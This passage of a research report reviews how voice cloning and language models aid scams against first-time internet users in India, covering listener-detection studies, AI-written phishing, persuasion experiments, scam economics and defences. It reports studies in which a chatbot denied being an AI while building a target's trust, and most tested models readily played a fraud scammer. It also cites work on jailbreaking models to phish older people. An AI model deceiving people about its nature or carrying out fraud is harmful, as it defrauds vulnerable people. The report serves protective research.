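Suppose Meena's next scam call comes in her son's voice. He sounds frightened and says he has had an accident and the hospital wants ₹8,000 now. The gas-refund caller needed half an hour to win her trust, but she trusts this caller immediately.

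### How cloning has improved

Cloning software copies features such as pitch, accent and rhythm from a recording of someone speaking. It can then read out any text in that person's voice, or make another speaker sound like them. Some tools need only a few seconds of speech, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* (2026). A short video on social media could therefore be enough to clone an ordinary person's voice.

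Clones have also become harder to detect. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two forensic voice examiners, who compare recordings for Czech criminal cases. The examiners caught 94% of fake English sentences from a 2022 system, but only 65% of those from a 2024 commercial service. In Czech, their working language, they caught 84% and 63%. Several of the other experiments below also used tools from 2024, so the clones of late 2026 are probably more convincing than the ones tested.

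### Does a clone sound like the same person?

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) explains that deciding whether a voice belongs to a particular person is a different task from deciding whether it is artificial. The first task matters more in a family emergency scam, because a mother who thinks she is hearing her son has no reason to wonder whether the voice is artificial.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning AI. When both were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener said "same" every time. When one was a clone of the speaker's voice, the median listener said "same" 83% of the time. For two people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners weren't just answering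 "same" to every pair.

Only about 27% of listeners accepted every clone as the real speaker, compared with 59% who accepted every genuine match. But a scammer can call many families and needs only a few to believe the voice.

### Does a clone sound human?

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to judge whether single clips were real or AI-generated. The participants correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

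*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found even less difference. Its 50 British listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human. In a second experiment, which also included other synthetic voices, the figures were 70% and 72%.

The table also includes an online listening game, which *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compares with a similar game from 2021. The last column gives d′, which measures discernment, with zero meaning guessing. Lavan and colleagues report an average d′ across listeners, and the other values are calculated from the overall percentages.

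| Experiment | Listeners | Synthetic voices called artificial | Real voices called artificial | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 33% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues, mixed voices | 50 | 30% | 28% | 0.13 |
| Listening game, 2021 | 472 | 73% | 27% | 1.21 |
| Listening game, 2026 | 1,768 | 71% | 36% | 0.92 |

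Lavan and colleagues gave listeners few cues for telling real voices from cloned ones. Listeners heard each voice read a single sentence, with breaths and other noises removed from both real and cloned recordings. Barrington and colleagues tested both scripted and unscripted speech, and the unscripted speech was easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 77% for unscripted clips and 57% for scripted ones.

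Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. That might expose some clones, but it also gives the scammer more time to persuade Meena, and she would still have to judge the voice by ear.

Lyu (2025) argues in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that voice cloning has crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". That seems about right for one clean sentence from a stranger, but the listeners in these experiments could still hear some difference in longer, natural speech, at least with older clones.

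Listeners do not seem to be better at telling AI voices from human ones when the clips are scams. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played the openings of fake bank, tax and prize calls to 22 people, who correctly identified only 37.5% of the voices as human or AI. But only two people recorded the human versions, reading from scripts with "um" and "uh" written in, so the recordings may have sounded unnatural. Most listeners took five of the eight human recordings for AI. The AI voices were stock voices, not clones of anyone.

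### Distrust of real voices

Convincing clones make people doubt real voices too. Lavan and colleagues used the same human recordings in two separate tests. Listeners judged 81% of them to be human when the other voices were stock synthetic ones, but only 62% when the others were clones.

Müller and Choong found a similar change over time. Players of the 2026 game caught slightly fewer fakes than those in 2021 and mistook more real voices for fakes. The researchers conclude that people have become more suspicious, not worse at hearing fakes. However, greater suspicion alone would have led players to catch more fakes. Players also became worse at telling real voices from fakes. Their d′, which measures this ability, fell from 1.21 to 0.92.

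The comparison is imperfect because the two games used different recordings, and anyone could play. Both games also showed difficult fakes more often than easy ones. Fakes from widely available commercial services were the hardest to spot, and players caught only 61% of them.

This distrust makes families overcautious. A mother who has heard about cloning might hang up on a son who really is in hospital. At the error rate in the 2026 game, people would mistake more than a third of real voices for fakes, though they would surely do better with their own children's voices.

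### Voices people know well

Nearly all these listeners were judging strangers' voices, but Meena has known her son's voice all his life. Several studies have tested whether familiarity helps, with mixed results.

In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), listeners found it easier to tell real speech from fake when they knew the speaker better, but the synthetic voices of the time were much cruder. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, used newer clones and the voices of Spanish celebrities. Their listeners were right 77% of the time about celebrities whose voices they knew and 74% of the time about the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In another experiment, people recognised a clone of a professor they knew as fake in only 37% of cases, according to Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human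 Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*

*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* used voice clones of pairs of people who knew each other. Strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy than the real recordings. People who knew the speaker rated the clones as less trustworthy or about the same, and rated them more favourably when they seemed accurate. These listeners seem to have noticed the flaws in poor clones, but they were rating recordings in a study rather than responding to a call for help.

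*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to a real scam. For each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, researchers cloned one person's voice and phoned the other from what appeared to be that person's number. They describe the combination as highly persuasive. Seven calls are too few to estimate how often such a scam would work, and the familiar number may have mattered as much as the voice. Still, the results suggest that knowing someone's voice well is poor protection if nothing prompts the listener to doubt it.

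### Other languages and phone lines

People judge voices better in a language they know. The 28 Spanish speakers in the study by López-Jareño and colleagues were right about 66% of the Spanish clips but only 55% of the Japanese ones.

There appears to be no published listening experiment in Hindi, Tamil or any other Indian language. Research on synthetic speech in these languages, such as *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM* (2026), has focused on detection software. Of the 40 human voices Lavan and colleagues used, only two had Indian accents, and both spoke English. A clone might reproduce a regional accent or village dialect badly, which would help families who speak it notice a fake, but this needs testing.

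Phone calls probably make clones harder to detect, because networks remove some of the sound a listener could use. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about a company's detection software, describes a test that imitates landlines and older mobile networks by keeping only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 hertz and then compressing the sound. Most listening experiments use much clearer recordings, so they may overstate how well people would detect clones on a cheap phone.

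The emotion of a scam call should also matter, though researchers can hardly test it fully. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people listen to cloned newsreaders' voices while doing a light memory task, which was to remember the previous item on a screen. The task did not generally make them less accurate, but it doesn't cause the distress of hearing that your child is in hospital.

### Training people to hear clones

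Unaided listeners are bad at detecting cloned voices, so several researchers have tried to train them. In *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (2024) gave American students a 15-to-20-minute lesson on five cues, including odd pauses and audible breaths. Other classes only read a short article about deepfakes. A month later, accuracy had risen by about 1 percentage point among students who took the lesson, which could be chance, and by 4 points among those who read the article.

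The lesson made students less likely to answer "unsure". Of the clips they had previously been unsure about, they correctly identified 85% of the fake ones but only about 20% of the real ones. They seem to have learned to call doubtful clips fake. The comparison between the groups is weak, though, because the researchers assigned whole classes to groups, apparently not at random, and only 32 students in the article group completed the study.

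Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with 30 Mandarin speakers in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*. After the participants listened to about 12 minutes of voices labelled "human" or "AI", their d′ for human speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54, which could be due to chance, but they became much more likely to call a voice AI. Two thirds of the training voices were AI, so the participants may have learned to expect more AI voices.

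Yang and colleagues also recorded brain activity. After training, participants' brains responded differently to human and synthetic speech, even though their answers had barely improved. Longer training might help people use a difference that their hearing already picks up, but this remains untested.

Other training has brought small gains at best. In a University College London experiment with 529 people, hearing examples of fakes beforehand raised accuracy by less than 4% on average, The Decoder reports. Müller and Choong's game gave players the right answer after every clip. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, with no further improvement after about 20. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up sooner.

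Like the Kenyan safety tips, the lessons made people more suspicious without clearly making them better at telling real from fake. The cues also go out of date. Listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study took pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker, but the synthetic voices had those too. Meena could be taught to listen for breathing, but that is also a surface cue, and the next version of the software might copy it.

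### How common is cloned-voice fraud?

*When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) reports that India has no separate official count of voice-cloning fraud. In its April 2026 paper, the Reserve Bank of India lists deepfake impersonation among fraudsters' tactics but doesn't say how often they use it. That leaves individual cases, four of which are in the table. The Mumbai and Nagpur police accounts are second-hand, from *The call will sound like your son* (Yuvrraj, 2026), and the Singapore case comes from Tabla's *Senior Minister Shanmugam Warns Internet-enabled Scams and AI Pose Challenges*.

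| Place | Who the victim thought was calling | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kolkata | An acquaintance, about a relative in hospital | ₹95,990 |
| Mumbai | A respected figure in the victim's community | ₹50 lakh |
| Nagpur | The city's police commissioner | Part of ₹1.63 crore lost in three linked frauds |
| Singapore | Government officials | S$4.9 million |

The Singapore victim lost about 200 times as much as the average scam victim there in 2025, but that loss equals only about 0.5% of Singapore's scam losses that year. The case shows how much damage a deepfake can do, but not how common deepfakes are.

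The evidence that a clone was involved also varies. In the Kolkata case, Seth reports that the caller sounded exactly like the victim's acquaintance. A good mimic could give the same impression, particularly to someone worried about a hospital bill. In Nagpur, police have arrested four people, so investigators may be able to find out how the gang produced the voice.

The origin of a voice is clearest when investigators find the person who made it. In January 2024, tens of thousands of American voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in a primary. Barrington and colleagues describe how a magician made the clone for a political consultant, who received a $6 million fine. But this was election interference, not payment fraud, and few families who lose ₹8,000 will get such an investigation.

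Companies that sell protection often describe a much bigger problem. Müller and Choong call voice-cloning phone scams "widespread" and cite a 2023 survey by McAfee, a security software company, but a survey can only measure how many people think they heard a clone. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.

Suppose 1,000 people receive impersonation calls, and 10 of the calls use a cloned voice. If these people judged voices as accurately as Barrington and colleagues' listeners, about 6 would correctly report a clone, and another 323 would report one after hearing a real human. A survey of all 1,000 would record 329 cloned-voice calls, more than 30 times the true number.

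### Why victims can't say whether a voice was cloned

Victims can be wrong about whether a scammer used a cloned voice. Someone who paid because the caller sounded like their son had no reason to suspect a clone at the time. If they later learn that their son never rang, they may infer from the fraud that the voice was AI-generated. Someone who has never heard of cloning may tell the police only that a man pretended to be their son.

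Police could settle the question only with a recording, and even then an expert might get it wrong. After the listening test, one examiner in Malinka and colleagues' study used the usual professional tools to compare the Czech recordings with genuine samples of each speaker. The examiner knew that some recordings were synthetic, but flagged only two of the four complete clones from the 2024 service as possibly synthetic. The tools scored the other two as similar to the real speaker, within the range of genuine recordings.

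In the listening test, the two examiners made opposite mistakes. One judged all 16 sentences in the genuine Czech recordings to be real but detected only 4 of the 16 sentences in complete clones made with the 2024 service. The other detected all 16 cloned sentences but judged only 5 of the genuine ones to be real. If police used this method to count cloned-voice fraud, the total would depend heavily on which expert listened. Neither examiner was confident in the judgments they got wrong, so in a real case they might well have called the evidence inconclusive.

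Such experts are also rare. At the time of the study, only three people in the Czech Republic did this work routinely, so police could not send them every small fraud case.

### Impersonation without cloning

Sceptics can point out that criminals were already very good at pretending to be someone else. In September 2026, police in three Indian states described "digital arrest" frauds with large losses:

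- In Surat, a couple lost ₹13 lakh over five days. The callers sent a fake police identity card and letters supposedly from the RBI and the Supreme Court, according to IANS's *Gujarat couple digitally arrested for five days defrauded of Rs 13 lakh* (2026).
- In Jaipur, an elderly couple lost ₹76 lakh to people who contacted them on WhatsApp and claimed to be police and anti-terrorism officers, as IANS's *Rajasthan Police arrest one more in 'digital arrest' fraud case* (2026) reports.
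- In Mumbai, a senior citizen lost ₹1.12 crore after impersonators threatened to arrest the family. The six people arrested included a bank manager, reports Mishra (2026), in *IIT grad, bank manager among 6 held for 'digital arrest' scam*.

Police may not have mentioned every method the scammers used, but none of these frauds needed a cloned voice. The victims had presumably never heard the officers speak, so any confident stranger could impersonate them. The same is true of Meena's gas company. Cloning an official's voice helps only if the victim already knows that voice, as people in Nagpur might know their police commissioner's.

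Even pretending to be a relative doesn't always require a voice clone. The RBI's paper describes fake family members and invented medical or legal emergencies as common in frauds against vulnerable people, without attributing them to AI. A scammer who cries over a bad phone line may be convincing enough. Cloning also takes more preparation, because the scammer needs a recording of the right person and has to know whom that person would ask for money.

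The loss figures also support the sceptics. Most of the money Indians report losing goes to investment fraud, which rarely depends on a relative's voice. Criminals may use cloned voices and faces of celebrities to advertise fake investments, but cloning the voice of Meena's son would not help them do that.

Voice-cloning scams could become a serious problem for small households, since a scammer faking a family emergency can ask for ₹3,000 as easily as ₹50 lakh. Much of today's safety advice teaches people to be wary of strangers. If that advice works, scammers will have more reason to imitate people their victims know, and a new internet user who has learned only to distrust unknown callers would not be ready for a call in her son's voice.

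## Automated and personalised persuasion

A cloned voice can get someone to listen to a scammer, but they still have to be persuaded. The man who rang Meena about a gas refund spent half an hour on her and couldn't talk to anyone else in that time. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a scammer's messages and hold much of the conversation.

Automated and personalised persuasion combines four changes, though people often talk about them as one. AI software writes fluently in many languages, tailors messages to each recipient, keeps conversations going for days, and costs very little per target. A criminal could benefit from any one of these alone, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

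### Fluent writing

Early language models wrote less effective scams than experts did. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked the link in phishing emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people designed using psychological techniques.

That gap had disappeared in a later experiment with models from 2024. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) emailed 101 volunteers, mostly found through universities. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of people to click. Emails written by human experts and emails written by fully automated software each got 54% to click, and emails written by software with a human editor got 56%.

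With only about 25 people in each group, the true rates could be almost 20 percentage points higher or lower. The volunteers had also signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they probably clicked more readily than they would on a message from a stranger. Both the experts and the software tailored their emails to each person, so the experiment can't show how much good writing contributed by itself.

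In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Some people got an untailored email written by a language model, and others got an untailored one written by a human. The click rate was 3.7% for the model's email and 4.1% for the human's, so the model's writing was no more effective than a competent person's.

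Software that writes fluently is therefore most useful to criminals who write badly or don't know the victim's language. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance scams, most of whom traffickers had forced into low-level jobs. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish messages, draft replies and translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French. The researchers don't mention any Indian language, and none of these experiments tested one.

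Older adults are the closest group to first-time users that researchers have tested. In Heiding and Lermen's *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California received up to three AI-written emails each. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, a rate of 4.5% across the 268 emails. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show that AI made the scams more effective. The paper calls the twelve "compromised", but they had only clicked a link, and many people who click would stop before losing money. One of the twelve, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment.

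### Tailored messages

Czybik and colleagues also had software search the web for each person's email address, summarise what it found and write an email based on the results. These tailored emails had a click rate of 10.0%, almost three times that of the general ones. But the two groups of recipients were different. The software could tailor emails only for people with some public information, while most recipients of general emails seem to have had none, and people with none clicked less often anyway. The table therefore compares people with similar amounts of public information.

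| Public information about the recipient | Tailored AI email | General AI email | General human email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Some | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| All recipients | 10.0% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Compared with general AI emails, tailored ones raised clicks by about two thirds among people with little or some public information about them, and hardly at all among people with a lot. Probably only a few hundred people in the first three rows got each general email, so these estimates are rough. Still, tailoring seems to have less than doubled the click rate.

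Human writers were much better than the software at getting people to click. Their tailored emails got 24.2% of 99 people to click, but writing 100 of them took nearly 12 hours, or about seven minutes each, while the software took 45 seconds.

Personal details make a phishing email more convincing only if they are correct. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 American workers, who knew the emails were fake. The workers said they would click 31.9% of the time when an email mentioned only their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when it also included their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. But wrong details gave emails away, such as a mention of lesson plans to someone who never wrote any.

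Studies of charity appeals found smaller effects. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, ran two experiments with about 650 Americans each, who could give some of a ten-cent bonus to six charities. In one experiment, matching an appeal to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion made no clear difference. In the other, matched appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for general ones. Appeals matched to a different kind of reader did no better than general ones in either experiment.

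Research on political opinions is similarly mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a study of 77,000 people in which personalisation was ineffective, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that other large studies found little benefit over a strong general message. But *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites a result in which GPT-4 with personal details had an 81.7% higher chance of increasing agreement than human debaters did. Because the comparison is with humans, it doesn't show how much the personal details added.

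Tailoring probably matters more in a scam than in a political argument because it can make the scammer's claimed identity believable. A caller who knew the date of Meena's last gas bill would seem to be from the gas company, whereas knowing her age wouldn't make an argument about taxes much stronger. Newcomers have left less information online than most people, but this may not protect them much, since the tailored emails worked best on people with little public information.

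### Long conversations

Gressel and colleagues tested whether software could build trust over a week. Each participant chatted by text with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day, believing both were human. One was a language model instructed to deny being an AI, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training. Both followed a plan based on real romance scams but kept the chats platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

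Of the 22 people who finished, about 10 (46%) installed the app for the AI partner and about 4 (18%) for the human. Participants also trusted the AI partner more and sent it at least 70% of their messages. One participant asked whether the partner was using AI and believed the denial. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly.

The experiment was small, and 10 of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The AI partner recommended a productivity app and the human partner recommended a puzzle game, so some people may have just preferred one app to the other. Real scammers have months of practice, and in many compounds managers threaten them if they miss their targets. The result shows that software can hold a person's trust for a week, but it is weak evidence that software does this better than a professional criminal.

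Such conversations are also hard to detect automatically. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance chats through three popular content filters, which correctly identified none of them. The early stages of a romance scam consist only of friendly messages like the ones in these chats.

### Persuading people to give money

Much larger experiments have compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In one, reported in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 2,888 people had a text chat and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Some chatted with an AI and some with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. A control group chatted about an unrelated subject.

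The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When people got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

Donating is more like being scammed than changing an opinion is, because people give up money and can't take it back. It is not very reassuring that the effect faded, because a scammer needs Meena to agree only once and keeps her money even if she changes her mind the next morning.

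But the donors were in a very different position from Meena. They had just received the £1 from the study, while a scammer's victim pays from her own savings. The charity was real, so the AI didn't have to overcome doubts about who would get the money. Nobody had to open a payment app or ignore a bank's warning. The participants had also agreed to have the conversation, whereas many people hang up on a stranger.

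Hackenburg and colleagues also tested persuasion on political issues. An AI changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, some of them world champions, mainly because it could supply so much information. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited its replies to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

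(An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), had found insufficient evidence of any overall difference between AI and human persuaders, but it covered older models.)

This advantage might shrink when the target is a first-time user. On a phone call, software has to speak about as slowly as a person, and someone who struggles to read won't get through a 294-word message. However, the AI in the week-long experiment kept its messages to 10–30 words and still won more trust than the human partners, so patience and constant attention may be enough.

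### Hidden persuasion and direct requests

The most realistic persuasion experiment found a much weaker effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some voters' chatbots argued against their views on a universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued with them.

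Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed support for a specific basic-income proposal by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while a single conversation with open persuasion changed it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

In the hidden-persuasion group, 40% of people never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be just 0.057 standard deviations among them. Brief remarks during other conversations don't seem to change many minds.

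A scammer is more like the AI that argued openly, so the small effect of hidden persuasion is not much reassurance about fraud. Meena's caller, for example, brings up the refund himself and keeps returning to it until she pays or hangs up. But Velez and colleagues paid their participants, while a scammer has to find people who will keep talking without being paid. If only a tiny share of people will, he needs a cheap way to reach a very large number.

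### Why low costs matter to poor users

A scammer's expected profit from each person he contacts is:

Profit per target = success rate × amount taken − contact cost

In this invented example, one target in 500 pays. A human caller costs ₹20 per target on average, since most people hang up quickly, and software costs ₹2. The table uses these figures for three sizes of loss.

| Amount taken from each victim | Expected takings per target | Profit with a human caller | Profit with software |
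|---|---|---|---|
| ₹500 | ₹1 | −₹19 | −₹1 |
| ₹3,000 | ₹6 | −₹14 | ₹4 |
| ₹50,000 | ₹100 | ₹80 | ₹98 |

Scammers could already profit from calling people with ₹50,000 to lose, and software makes those targets only slightly more profitable. The bigger change is for people with ₹3,000, whom scammers used to lose money by calling but can now target at a profit. Human callers also have limited hours and prefer to spend them on richer targets, whereas software can pursue everyone at once.

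The assumed cost of software is realistic, at least for text. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current language models run a simulated scam in which a seller offers free furniture and asks for a $35 to $70 delivery fee in advance. Each model also played the buyer. The 1,200 conversations cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each (a little over ₹1).

Buyers paid in 61% of the conversations, but the buyers were software, so this rate doesn't predict how many people would pay. Eight of the ten models played the scammer in almost every conversation, and only one refused every time. Some of the others protected the buyer without refusing, by agreeing to take payment on delivery.

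Heiding and colleagues made a similar profit calculation for their phishing emails. They assumed each successful fraud brings in $136. Since nobody knows how many clicks end in a loss, they used the rates at which visitors to ordinary business websites become customers. At the middle rate of 2.35%, a scammer in a country with average world wages would earn about $1 an hour more by writing expert emails than in an ordinary job, and $98 an hour more by using the automated system. The system would need about 9,900 targets to recover its development cost.

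They warn that these profit estimates are probably too high, because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money. If only 0.6% of clicks end in a loss, which is the low estimate, the number of targets needed rises to about 46,000. Calculations like these show which way costs push a scammer's choices, but can't predict how much fraud will result.

Scams for small sums were already worthwhile without AI. More than half of the frauds reported in India involve ₹10,000 or less, and these average about ₹2,200. At ₹20 per contact, a scam of that size breaks even if one target in 110 pays. Many existing scams must therefore have cheaper callers or better success rates than the table assumes. Cheaper contact would let scammers also target people who are less likely to pay, or who have even less money.

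### What software doesn't make cheaper

The formula leaves out the cost of collecting the money. If mule accounts and frozen payments take 30% of whatever a victim sends, and arranging each payment costs another ₹1,200, the scammer keeps ₹900 of a ₹3,000 payment. If one target in 500 pays, the scammer gets ₹1.80 per target, less than the ₹2 the software costs. With payments of ₹50,000, the scammer would still make about ₹66 per target after all costs.

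Controls that make mule accounts scarcer or more expensive could therefore protect poor users most, even if they don't stop large frauds. Small payments also leave more traces, because to collect ₹30 lakh a gang needs 1,000 victims who lose ₹3,000 each but only 60 who lose ₹50,000, and any victim might report the account.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed scam gangs' staff between 2022 and 2025 and found that the gangs had not fully automated their work. At one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust with them, mostly through scripted text chats. Software could take over much of this work, but workers said that forced labour was still cheaper than AI services. That may have changed, since the text chats in Squire's test cost a cent or two each.

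In all 145 interviews, workers said that senior staff took over once a victim was ready to invest. Gangs didn't trust software with that stage because a mistake could waste weeks of work. They have less reason to be careful with a ₹3,000 scam because they lose almost nothing if a conversation fails.

### Have scam attempts increased?

If AI has made it much cheaper to contact people, scammers should be contacting more of them. Many reports give large numbers, but none is a good measure of this. Francia and colleagues cite an industry group's count of just over one million phishing attacks in the first three months of 2025. They conclude that such reports can't reliably show whether attacks are becoming more targeted, because each source counts something different.

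In the United States, reports of high-loss impersonation scams against people aged 60 and over more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, according to official data cited by Heiding and Lermen. The increase began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI cannot explain all of it.

Indian fraud seems to be shifting towards smaller sums. Dividing reported losses by the Home Ministry's count of complaints gives an average of about ₹1.19 lakh in 2024, ₹94,000 in 2025 and ₹80,000 in the first half of 2026 (an early figure that may rise). This pattern would appear if it became cheaper for scammers to contact people, but also if victims reported small losses more often.

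In Singapore, by contrast, the number of scam cases fell in 2025 and the average loss rose. Criminals there presumably have the same software as criminals elsewhere, so other factors can outweigh any effect of AI on the totals.

Most of these figures leave out the calls and messages that people ignored. India could measure attempts more directly by asking a random sample of households every few months how many suspicious calls and messages they received in the past week. Including people with basic phones would show whether scammers were starting to contact poorer users more often, even if few of those users had lost money yet.

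## Which defences still work against AI-made scams

A defence can keep working while the people who use it lose more money than before. If training cuts Meena's expected losses by 20%, and AI then doubles everyone's expected losses, training still cuts hers by 20%. But her expected losses are now higher than an untrained person's were before AI.

A defence can hold up against AI-made scams in two ways. It keeps its effect if it still cuts losses by the same proportion as before, and it keeps losses down if people who have it lose no more than people without it lost before scammers used AI.

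### The break-even point

Let L be the average loss without the defence before AI, r the share of losses the defence prevents, and k the number by which AI multiplies losses. The average loss for someone with the defence is then:

Loss with the defence = L × k × (1 − r)

This exceeds L when k is greater than 1 ÷ (1 − r). If training prevents 20% of losses, the break-even value of k is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25.

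Suppose untrained people lose ₹1,000 a year to scams and trained people lose ₹800. If AI raises both losses by 25%, they become ₹1,250 and ₹1,000. If AI doubles them, they become ₹2,000 and ₹1,600. Training then saves ₹400 a person instead of ₹200, so it is a better investment than before, even though trained people now lose more than untrained people used to.

The table applies the formula to three earlier results, assuming that AI doesn't weaken the defence itself.

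| Defence and what researchers measured | Reduction | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|
| Audio game in Uganda, people who lost money | 20% | 1.25 |
| Alipay's blunt warning, fraud cases compared with an older warning | 46% | 1.85 |
| Best warning in the British simulation, fraudulent payments | 81% | 5.3 |

Nobody has measured k for payment scams. It depends on how many people scammers reach, what share of them pay and how much each victim loses. Wider reach alone could raise it above 1.25. Bird and Mazer report that 61% of Ugandan digital finance users faced a scam attempt in a year and 9% lost money. If cheaper contact let scammers reach everyone, and the same share of targets paid, about 15% would lose money and k would be about 1.6. k could be lower if the people scammers now ignore are harder to fool.

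### Experiments with AI-made scams

*Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investor Scams* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2024) reports the closest thing to a direct test, a Canadian investment experiment. Each of the 2,010 participants got $10,000 in simulated money and had to invest all of it across six posts on a mock social media feed, three for genuine investments and three for scams. Participants earned more if their investments did well.

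One group saw conventional scams with grammar mistakes. The other three saw versions enhanced with cheap AI tools, with additions such as polished text and a video of a fake expert. Of these three groups, one had no protection, one first read a post about the warning signs of investment scams, and one had a simulated browser tool that labelled suspicious posts.

Without protection, people put 9 percentage points more of their money into the AI-enhanced scams than into the conventional ones. The team's report gives this as a 2% increase, which must be a misprint. *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, the Ontario Securities Commission's summary of the experiment, gives 22%, which fits a rise from about 41% to 50%. Someone who spread the money evenly over all six posts would also have put 50% into scams.

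AI increased the money people put into scams by 22%. The warning-signs post cut the money going into AI-enhanced scams by 10%, and the labels cut it by 31%. People who read the post therefore still put about 10% more into AI-enhanced scams than unprotected people put into conventional ones (1.22 × 0.90 = 1.10), while people with labels put in about 16% less.

The experiment can't show whether either defence works as well against AI-made scams as against conventional ones, because it didn't test them against conventional scams. The labels also had an unrealistic advantage, since the simulated tool flagged every scam. The tool also flagged one genuine investment, which the published amounts imply got roughly 10% of people's money, compared with about 26% for each of the two unlabelled genuine investments. People may have liked it less anyway, but the label could also have made them overcautious.

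Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, tested 144 older adults in China on scam conversations that an AI model had drafted. All participants first read the same material about scammers' tactics. Some had no further training, while others also chatted with an AI scammer, advised an AI playing the victim, or read example scam chats. Everyone then picked out the tactics in the test conversations.

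People who had chatted with the scammer or advised the victim did better than those who had only read the material. But participants knew that every test conversation was a scam, so the test could not show whether anyone was overcautious or would have refused to pay. A month later, 84 people took another test and the groups no longer differed. With only 17 to 31 people in each group, that test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

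In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) gave 76 American adults a three-minute lesson on thinking independently and checking important information through another source. Another 75 learned about software updates, backups and passwords. On a quiz that included AI-made threats, the first group scored 65% and the second 57%. The quiz came straight after the lesson and rewarded answers that matched it, so it shows that people understood the advice but doesn't show whether they would follow it during a scam call.

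Two other studies add little evidence on whether training works. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes a trial of personalised training with 51 students, but the trial measured the outcome with a multiple-choice quiz. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites an 11-month study of about 9,000 staff. Those who had fallen for earlier phishing emails were two to three times as susceptible to AI-written ones, even after awareness training. This compares people with different histories, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

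No published trial appears to have compared trained and untrained people on how much money they lose to AI-made scams or how they respond to a relative's cloned voice. The best available way to judge most defences is to work out what each one relies on and whether AI takes that away.

### Surface cues and scammers' tactics

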